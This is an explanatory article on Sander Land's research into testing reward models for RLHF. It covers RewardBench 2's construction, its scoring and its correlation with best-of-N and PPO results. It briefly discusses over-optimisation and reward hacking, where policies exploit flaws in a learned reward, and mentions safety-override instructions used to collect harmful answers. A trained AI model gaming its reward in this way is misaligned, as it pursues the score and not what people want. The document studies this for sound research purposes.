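# Sander Land on measuring the quality of reward models

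## What reward models do and what Sander Land has published on testing them

Sander Land is a machine learning researcher who has co-written two papers on how to test reward models. A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. AI companies use these scores to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score replaces a person's judgment during that training, so developers need a way to check it. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are already labeled as better or worse. Land helped build one of these benchmarks in 2025. A year later, he and a colleague published a method for finding wrong labels in it and in several others.

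### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF is useful because many goals are easy to judge but hard to write down as a formula. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a backflip. A person who watches two attempts can say which is better without being able to define a good backflip in code. Helpful answers are also easier to recognize than to define.

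Developers begin with a language model that has learned to follow instructions from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then collect comparisons of answers. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how labelers see a prompt (the user's question or task) with two or more answers and mark the one they prefer, sometimes adding how strongly. The preferred answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Language models now do much of this judging. For example, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models in *RewardBench 2* using two data sets, one of which held about 270,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

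Developers next build the reward model. They usually copy a language model, replace its final layers with a single layer that outputs one number, and train it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model itself, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

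Nobody reads most of the answers written in that last stage, so the quality of the reward model matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. If the reward model gives higher scores for a feature that people do not value, the algorithm trains the policy to produce that feature. For example, Lambert and colleagues cite 2023 work by Singhal and others, who found a strong correlation between the length of an answer and its reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented the general pattern, called over-optimisation, the same year. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) recount it in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*: as optimisation drives the learned reward up, performance on the real task levels off or gets worse. Developers of older automatic metrics, which score the output of a finished system, have faced the same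 problem. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two fields do the same job in near isolation and so repeat each other's mistakes, including susceptibility to spurious correlations.

Developers can train a model without a reward model. For code or mathematics, they can run unit tests or check the final answer. They can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods Shi and colleagues studied, which trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected pairs. Neither method has made reward models unnecessary. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) notes that checkers only partly replace reward models, which also cover questions outside mathematics and coding that may have no known right answer. Shi and colleagues note that DPO has its own over-optimisation problem.

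### What the score means

Most reward models of this kind rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let a and b be the scores of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. It then predicts that A wins with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of three gives about 95%. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

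During training, the labels are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, this means lowering log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)). This penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped.

*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a large model from Cohere, where Land then worked, describes how the company trained and used its reward model. Cohere trained this Bradley-Terry model on soft labels, which are target probabilities rather than a plain win or loss. The target was 0.999 for pairs with a gold-standard preference and 0.5 for gold-standard ties. The company found that reward models memorise their data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over it. It therefore trained in two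 stages, the first on about 4 million lower-quality samples relabelled by a group of reward models, and the second on about 350,000 high-quality samples. Cohere then used the finished reward model in training, evaluation and data filtering, so its errors could affect all three.

### Best-of-N sampling and PPO

Two uses of a reward model recur in the research on testing them. The simpler is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, 1.1 and −0.4, the user sees the second. The policy's weights, the numbers that determine how it writes, stay as they were. A bad reward model can do only limited harm here, since the worst outcome is the poorest of N answers that the policy would have written anyway. (Developers sometimes train a model on the winning answers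 afterwards, as Cohere did for its multilingual work, but that is a further step.)

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it does change the weights. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that did better than expected while keeping each update small. Then the altered policy writes the next batch. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Cohere, which used a different algorithm for the same purpose, writes the objective as the average of

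R − β · KL

where R is the reward, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

Best-of-N sampling draws every answer from the same unchanged policy, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy to produce answers that score well. As PPO training continues, the reward model may have to score text that looks less and less like the text it learned from. A reward model that picks well among a fixed policy's answers may therefore not guide a changing policy well, and a benchmark could predict the first ability without predicting the second.

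### Testing by accuracy

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the result, but that takes a full training run for every candidate. So before 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on comparisons held back from earlier RLHF projects. The human labelers had disagreed so often that accuracy on these sets could not exceed a ceiling of somewhere between 60 and 70%.

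On 20 March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced *RewardBench*, which it called the first benchmark for reward models. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gets 50%.

To avoid disagreement among labelers, Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check. Some items compare working code with a buggy version of the same code. Others compare a refusal with dangerous instructions, or a plain answer with a polished one that responds to a slightly different question. The four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) contain a total of 2,985 items. A fifth section, with half the weight of the others, contains about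 17,000 comparisons from older test sets. The best of more than 80 models tested scored 89.0 overall. It reached 96.9% on ordinary chat but only 76.8% on hard chat, so the test could still distinguish between good reward models. A year later, Cohere reported 92.7% for its internal reward model.

This kind of accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it ignores the size of the gap between scores. A pair scored 2 and 1 counts the same as a pair scored 2 and 1.99, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives about 73% for the first and barely over 50% for the second. Accuracy also depends entirely on the labels. Lambert and colleagues reason that a good reward model should always choose the answer verified as better. This is reasonable if the verification was sound, but if a label is wrong, the better reward model is marked wrong for choosing the better answer.

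Researchers rely on these scores, including in one of Land's own papers. Shi, Land and three co-authors tested whether various ways of training without a reward model produced better answers. They compared a trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. A closed-source reward model scored both answers, and they converted the two scores into a win probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. They trusted this reward model because it ranked first on RewardBench, which they took to validate it as a reliable proxy for human preferences. But first place only shows that a reward model puts labelled pairs in the right order more often than its rivals. It doesn't show that the gaps between its scores are accurate, and the win probability depends on those gaps.

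### Land's career and his two papers

By the time of that paper, reward models were part of Land's job. A 2024 conference biography, PyData Amsterdam's *Sander Land*, describes him as a machine learning engineer at Cohere working on reward modelling, model evaluation and post-training (everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text). *Sander Land*, his profile on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data sets, lists six papers, including the *Command A* report. He has since moved to Writer, another company that sells AI to businesses. He is also known for work on tokenizers, the components that cut text into pieces for a language model, and especially on "under-trained" tokens, which hardly ever appear in a model's training data.

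The first of the two papers on testing reward models is *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the 2024 benchmark, built largely from prompts that had not been public before. Malik and colleagues released it on 2 June 2025, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published it in 2026. Saumya Malik is the first of its seven authors and Nathan Lambert is the last. Land is third, after Valentina Pyatkin and ahead of Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith and Hannaneh Hajishirzi. Land is from Cohere, and the other six are from the Allen Institute for AI. All of those six except Malik had also worked on the first RewardBench.

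The second paper, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), appeared on 28 May 2026. It uses the answers of 114 models to find benchmark items whose labels are probably wrong. Land, the first author, and Daniel M. Bikel both give Writer as their affiliation. The ACL Anthology, the archive of the main conferences on language processing, lists the paper on Land's author page under the 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).

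In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last has often supervised it, while a place in the middle can mean almost anything. Seven people share credit for the design and conclusions of RewardBench 2, and the order of their names does not show which parts were Land's. He very likely led the audit, but its claims are Bikel's as well. The audit covers RewardBench 2 along with other benchmarks, and finds fault with some of RewardBench 2's labels. This is not evidence that Land changed his mind, since people who build a data set are often well placed to know where it might be weak. His six co-authors on RewardBench 2 are not authors on the audit, so its conclusions cannot be attributed to them.

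On his own, Land has published little about testing reward models. His 2024 PyData Amsterdam talk was about tokenizers, as was the conference presentation recorded in Underline's *Sander Land*. His closest contributions are a handful of technical threads on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, in about August 2024 he opened one called "High disagreement samples" on the page for a cleaned version of RewardBench, and another called "Interpretation of scores" on the page for a reward model from the Chinese developer Skywork. The titles show that he was looking at individual benchmark items and the meaning of scores well before either paper came out, but they don't state his positions, for which the joint papers are the record.

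## How RewardBench 2 was built from unseen human prompts

Malik and colleagues wanted to fix two faults of the first RewardBench. The best reward models scored so high on it that it could hardly separate them any more, and many of its prompts came from tests that developers also use to judge finished chatbots. In its newsletter, Ai2 (2025) described the replacement as "substantially harder" and more closely correlated with how well reward models work in practice. (The ICLR website lists the paper under a different title, *RewardEval*.)

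### Saturation and prompt overlap

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the top models, and the first RewardBench was close to that point. A results table in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) includes seven reward models with averages between 89.4 and 93.6. The newest model in the table scores 89.7 on hard chat, where the leading model of 2024 scored only 76.8. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares five reward models, of which INF-ORM has the highest average, 95.0.

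Prompt overlap is a subtler problem. Suppose a reward model benchmark takes its questions from MATH, a well-known set of competition problems, and a developer later tests the trained policy on MATH. A reward model that has already seen those problems will do well on the benchmark and will also pick out correct answers when the policy is tested on MATH. The benchmark will then appear to predict real performance, but it may not do so for problems the reward model hasn't seen. Malik and colleagues argue that anyone who reports such a correlation must first rule out overlap as the cause. This was impossible with most earlier benchmarks, because RM-Bench and two others reuse the prompts of the first RewardBench, and half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) consists of questions from five standard tests, including MATH.

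A reward model's training data can also overlap with a benchmark. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, zhilin123 recounts how Nathan Lambert showed that a popular Skywork set of 80,000 preference pairs, which had topped the first RewardBench, accidentally overlapped with it. Skywork then released a second version without the 4,957 overlapping pairs.

Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had fitted their reward models to the first RewardBench, so its scores no longer reflected general quality. They call this wider pattern metric capture. As evidence, they report that scores on the old and new benchmarks agree less for outside models than for models they trained themselves, but they give no figure for the outside models. The difference could also arise without metric capture, because scores on two benchmarks agree more when the models vary widely in quality. The outside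 models are nearly all good, whereas the researchers deliberately made some of their own bad by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the training data.

RewardBench 2 also reports a cleaner comparison, between two reward models trained from the same base model with the same settings. One was trained on Skywork's pairs alone and the other on Skywork's pairs plus 270,000 others. Adding the extra pairs lowered the score on the old benchmark from 87.1 to 85.9 but raised the score on the new one from 65.8 to 68.0. Metric capture would predict this pattern if Skywork had selected its pairs to do well on existing benchmarks. But the evidence is weak, because each model comes from a single training run and the differences are small.

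### Where the prompts and answers come from

Most of the new prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Part of WildChat is public, so Malik and colleagues used unreleased queries. They sorted these with software that rates text quality and a classifier that identifies the topic, then reviewed them by hand. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of finished models to make sure none overlapped. About 3,000 candidates passed the first selection, and further checking cut them to 1,865.

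Only about 70% of the prompts are unseen questions from real users. Another 450, about a quarter of the total, are adapted from CoCoNot, a public data set about when a model should decline a request. The researchers wrote the remaining 102 with help from AI models. Ai2 has since published all the prompts and their labels, so they are no longer unseen and any developer can train on them.

People wrote the prompts, but language models wrote nearly all the answers. The researchers used 20 different language models because, if one had written all the correct answers, reward models from its family would have had an unfair advantage. In a side experiment, they had reward models rank the answers of eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models gave slightly higher rankings to text from the model they were built on. Those built on Ai2's Tulu, for example, ranked Tulu's answers higher than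 reward models built on Llama or Qwen did.

### Correct answers instead of preferred ones

A benchmark can label an answer as better because someone preferred it or because it is correct. Half of PPE uses people's votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots, and the benchmark RMB uses a language model's preferences. Malik and colleagues chose correctness, arguing that preferences are subjective and that a benchmark built on them makes one group's taste the target for everyone's training. They also wanted to predict how well trained models do on tests of skill, most of which have right answers.

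The drawback is that a benchmark of correct answers mostly leaves out tact, tone and the quality of a poem, which no automatic checker can judge in a reward model's place. The choice seems to make some difference to the results. Over 17 reward models that the researchers trained, RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with the half of PPE that tests correctness and 0.89 with the half that records human preferences. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

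What counts as correct depends on the domain:

| Domain | Items | Source of the prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Real users | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Real users, with an added constraint | A program confirms that it obeys the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Real users | It matches the majority answer of several models, and a person confirms it |
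| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot | It declines properly under written rules, which GPT-4o applies and a person checks |
| Focus | 495 | Real users | It responds to the original prompt, not an altered one |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers | A person confirms it |

The factuality labels come entirely from language models. Some of the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. Others come from models that the researchers told to insert subtle errors, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" in an explanation of cricket. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removed many doubtful labels, but not those that both models got wrong. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect than the planted ones, but there were too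 few of them to fill the factuality section of the benchmark.

For precise instruction following, the researchers added a demand such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence" to a real question. A program can check whether an answer meets the demand, but it is unclear whether a poor answer that does is better than a good answer that does not. To avoid this problem, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also dropped the most extreme demands, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

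For math, the researchers sampled five answers from each of several models and treated the most common result as the right one. A small language model then judged which answers matched it. Real users' questions produce answers with different units and rounding, which made both steps too unreliable, so the researchers checked every item by hand. One question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer is an acute scalene triangle, and all three rejected answers are obtuse triangles.

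Every safety item pairs one proper refusal with three answers that comply with the request. Most recent models refuse such requests, so the researchers had to collect the bad answers from weaker models or use instructions that override a model's safety training. They left out categories on which developers disagree, such as whether a chatbot should talk as if it were human. Because the refusal is always correct, a reward model that favored every refusal would score well on these items. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including harmless questions that sound dangerous, where refusing is wrong.

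For the focus section, a language model altered each prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompt served as the rejected answers to the original. For example, one user asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers are fluent essays about the bomb's effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. For this section, the researchers checked the method by hand but did not check each item.

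### Scoring

In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four separately and gets the point only if the correct answer scores highest. Random guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on the first RewardBench, which leaves more room between a guess and a perfect score. One of the reward models trained on swapped labels scored 6.1, below chance, because it had learned to prefer bad answers.

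The Ties section covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct answers. Here are invented scores from three reward models for three correct answers and two wrong ones:

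| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Pink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Model A passes both tests. Its lowest correct score, 4.2 for violet, is 2.2 points above brown, and its correct answers differ by only 0.8. Model B passes the first test, since violet beats brown by half a point, but fails the second because it scores red 6 points above violet for no good reason. Model C fails both because it scores brown above violet. All three score red highest, so comparing only red with a few wrong answers would not distinguish them. In training, a reward model like B would push the policy to answer "red" every time.

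Many developers use an ordinary language model as a judge instead of a dedicated reward model. Malik and colleagues asked these judges either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever result was higher. Judges often give several answers the same rating, so a correct answer that ties with one other for first place earns half a point. Ties questions can have more than 20 answers, so the benchmark's code always uses ratings for them, according to the instructions copied on Ecosyste.ms.

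The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Because Ties has far fewer questions than Focus, each Ties question counts almost five times as much as a Focus question. Two reward models with the same average can also have very different strengths. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert recommended judging models on the "dimensions that matter most" to the user instead of on a single score.

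### Why scores fell by about 20 points

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. In their published figures, the 17 reward models they trained average 76.8 on the old benchmark and 56.6 on the new one. The change of format could produce a drop of that size by itself, so the unseen prompts may not be the cause.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. It gets 90% on the first RewardBench, which has one wrong answer per prompt. On RewardBench 2 it has to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would do this about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so its score would fall 17 points even if the questions were no harder. The comparisons are not independent, because a correct answer that scores above one wrong answer will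 probably score above the others too, so the drop should be somewhat smaller.

Cubing each model's old score in this way gives a rough prediction to set against its actual result:

| Reward models | First RewardBench | Prediction from format alone | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 trained by the researchers (average) | 76.8 | 50.3 | 56.6 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 95.0 | 85.7 | 76.5 |
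| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 90.8 | 74.9 | 66.5 |

For the researchers' own models, the drop expected from the format alone is bigger than the real one, so the prompts aren't needed to explain it. The two outside models score 8 or 9 points lower than expected from the format. Metric capture would produce this pattern, because a model fitted to the old benchmark loses that advantage on a new one. But two models are too few to show that metric capture is the cause, and the two benchmarks also cover different skills. Malik and colleagues report no experiment that changes the prompts and keeps the format the same, which would be needed to measure the effect of unseen prompts.

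The new benchmark also ranks the researchers' own models in nearly the same order as the old one, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores. Three deliberately or unusually bad models raise this figure, but the other 14 still give about 0.90. RewardBench 2 correlates similarly (0.96) with RM-Bench, which reuses old prompts. Someone choosing among these models would have learned much the same from any of the three benchmarks. The better argument for unseen prompts is that they remove one possible explanation when benchmark scores agree with later tests of the policy.

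### Whether saturation has returned

When RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, the top score was 77.2, from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. The best dedicated reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 76.7 overall. It scored above 95 on safety and focus, but 69.9 on math and only 37.2 on precise instruction following, so most of the room for improvement was in a few domains.

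A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) compared a new way of judging answers with existing systems. The best existing system was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.1, though Land and Bikel's audit calls that model's results into question. Close behind was the system described in *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which gives Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, written criteria for judging answers instead of relying on a newly trained reward model. The criteria raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 75.6 to 82.3, with the largest gain in Ties, from 56.9 to 82.4. It already scored 93 on focus without the criteria, but even with them it reached only 52.5 on precise instruction following. These scores suggest that RewardBench 2 as a whole is not yet saturated, but that its focus section no longer leaves much room to separate the best models.

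## Whether a benchmark score predicts the trained model

RewardBench 2 can still separate most reward models, but that is useful only if the higher-scoring ones lead to better answers. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-N sampling and PPO. In best-of-N sampling, reward models with higher scores usually gave better results. In PPO, the benchmark identified the very bad reward models but not the best ones, and the three with the highest scores trained some of the weakest policies.

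### Best-of-N sampling

The best-of-N experiment covered 113 reward models. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. For each reward model, the researchers graded only the answers it scored highest. The average grade correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Of the benchmark's sections, factuality best predicted the average grade, and math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

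This result depends on which model wrote the answers. The researchers also tried three stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of their answers were correct. If 15 of 16 answers are right, picking one at random succeeds 94% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes a good reward model from a bad one. That is a sensible reason to use a weaker model, but it also means the benchmark score may matter less to a developer whose model is already good at the task.

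The correlation also depends on including bad reward models. Malik and colleagues published individual scores for the 17 reward models in their PPO experiment. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark and best-of-N results is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three worst. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing among good reward models. None of the seven tests measures safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward models with high safety scores select safer answers.

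### PPO

For the PPO experiment, the researchers used each of the 17 reward models to train a separate copy of Tulu 3 8B SFT. They averaged each trained copy's results on nine tasks. Tulu 3 8B SFT itself averages 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 trained on preference pairs without a reward model, averages 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
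| Tulu-based, trained on Tulu's preference pairs (some also on Skywork's) | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, with very low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama-based | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. Even a reward model that scored 41.4 raised the policy's score to 56.4. One that scored 22.1 left the policy's score about the same, and one that scored 6.1 lowered it to 38.0.

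Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. When the three very low scorers are excluded, it is −0.72, so among the other 14, higher benchmark scores tended to go with worse policies.

The flat results in the top row may partly reflect a ceiling. Tulu 3 8B DPO was trained on the same preference data and also scored near 60, which may be about the highest score this data can produce on these tasks. If so, better reward models could not have raised the scores further. Malik and colleagues also reported the best saved version of the policy from each reward model's runs, which hides any decline later in training.

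### The lineage explanation

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can still produce a worse policy in PPO. One Llama-based reward model scores 72.6 on RewardBench 2, and a Tulu-based one scores 49.8. The Llama-based model also does better in best-of-N sampling, where its 56.4 is the highest of all 17 models and the Tulu-based model gets 48.0. But in PPO, the Llama-based model produces a policy that scores 54.5, barely above the starting point, while the Tulu-based model produces one that scores 60.2. The first RewardBench, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE also rank the Llama-based model higher, so they would not have predicted the PPO result either.

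Malik and colleagues explain the reversal by a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, which can be in lineage or in prompts. Models share a lineage if they have the same base model and the same post-training steps. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta post-trained the first and Ai2 the second, so their lineages differ. The prompts differ when a reward model is trained only on Skywork's pairs, because PPO uses other prompts.

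Some of the 17 reward models differ only in the model they started from, which allows a cleaner comparison. All those below had the same learning rate and one pass over the data:

| Preference pairs used to train the reward model | Policy from Tulu-based reward models | Policy from Llama-based reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu's | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu's and Skywork's | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

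Starting from Llama instead of Tulu lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, while scores from reward models with the same recipe differed by about 1 point, which is good evidence that the effect is real in this experiment. The effect of the prompts looks smaller. Policies trained with the two Tulu-based reward models that used only Skywork's pairs scored about 1 to 4 points below those in the top row of the earlier table.

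The experiment is much weaker evidence for a general rule about lineage. It has one starting policy and three reward models from another lineage, all built on the same Llama model. The researchers used only reward models that share Tulu's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated in PPO, so they tested none built on Qwen or Gemma. They also did not run the reverse experiment, training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should produce the better policy in that experiment. The gap did remain when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

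Their finding that reward models lean towards their own base model's answers makes the lineage explanation more plausible. The lean remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every possible one-word reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

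A general lean towards Tulu's style can't by itself explain the PPO results. PPO compares answers that the policy wrote, so a bonus that every Tulu answer receives cancels out. The Llama-based reward models aren't bad at judging Tulu's answers either, because they did best in the best-of-N experiment, where Tulu 3 8B SFT also wrote the answers. The cause is more likely to be the size of the gaps between scores, or what happens once the policy starts to change.

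### Reward variance

Lineage can't be the only reason that PPO is harder to predict. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama model they used as the policy, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as a substitute for human judgment and measured how well the others' accuracy predicted the trained policy's quality. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO, even though every reward model shared the policy's lineage. Reward models with similar accuracy could also lead to quite different policies.

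Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified one thing that accuracy leaves out. They call it reward variance: how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that a particular policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four answers, numbered from worst to best, and two reward models score them:

| Reward model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
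|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.1025 |

P is more accurate, but best-of-N sampling picks answer 4 with either model because only the order matters. PPO and similar algorithms reinforce an answer more strongly the further its score is above the average. Answer 4 is 0.015 above average under P and 0.45 above average under Q, so it is reinforced 30 times as strongly under Q. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to 1 / variance^(1/3), so it becomes ten times as long if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000.

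Multiplying all of P's scores by 30 would remove its disadvantage, so Razin and colleagues first put every reward model on a common scale. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model gives this policy's answers nearly the same score, even if it separates other answers well. A reward model can therefore be a good choice for one policy and a poor one for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy.

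In another experiment, they used several reward models to train a small language model, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for human judgment. After one pass over the prompts, the improvement in ArmoRM's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. High variance also does not guarantee better answers, since training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the answers did not improve correspondingly.

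Low variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models improved Tulu so little in PPO. Malik and colleagues cite this work but did not test whether low variance accounts for their results.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization can also make a benchmark score a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the policy's answers drifting away from those the reward model was trained on. A benchmark with fixed answers can't measure this drift.

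*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three kinds of reward model gave similar results in best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained with two of them quickly got worse during PPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows that the choice of reward model can also depend on when the policies are compared. Its reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before judging. The policy trained with a specially trained judge had the higher peak rating, 803, but it had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

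Larger reward models seem less prone to the problem. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push its policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept the length much more stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes the first RewardBench as a useful proxy that does not always predict the quality of the trained policy.

### Later evidence on lineage

Studies with other models suggest that a reward model can work well even when its lineage differs from the policy's. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models built on InternLM, a Chinese model family, were used to train a Llama policy. With the smaller reward model, the policy's score on the chat test AlpacaEval rose from 23.7 to 48.6, but its score on FoFo, a test of following format instructions, fell from 37.0 to 30.6. The experiment shows that mismatched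 reward models can help, but it had no matched InternLM policy for comparison, so it does not show how much the mismatch hurt.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, came closer to repeating the PPO experiment. They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models built on various base models, but they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and tested the policies on cultural knowledge. Scores on their own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for scores on a translated version of the first RewardBench. So a benchmark can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning across different base models, at least when it tests the same skills as the final evaluation.

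Matching a reward model's training data to the policy may matter as much as matching its lineage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes training a Qwen policy with each of two Llama-based reward models. The policy won 26.8% of comparisons when the reward model had been trained on pairs of the policy's own answers, and 22.4% when it had been trained on the better answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both reward models had the same mismatch in lineage, so the mismatch can't explain the difference. However, Wen and colleagues found that testing accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve predictions, so data that helps in training a reward model may not help in testing one.

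### Better predictors

The most direct later test of RewardBench 2 is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026). They trained four small policies with 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They modified the official scoring by leaving out the Ties section and replacing the benchmark's labels with the preferences of ArmoRM, which also judged the policies. Accuracy under this modified scoring correlated negatively with improvement in the policies. Because the labels were replaced, this result is better evidence about the benchmark's prompts and answers than about its labels. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better predictor.

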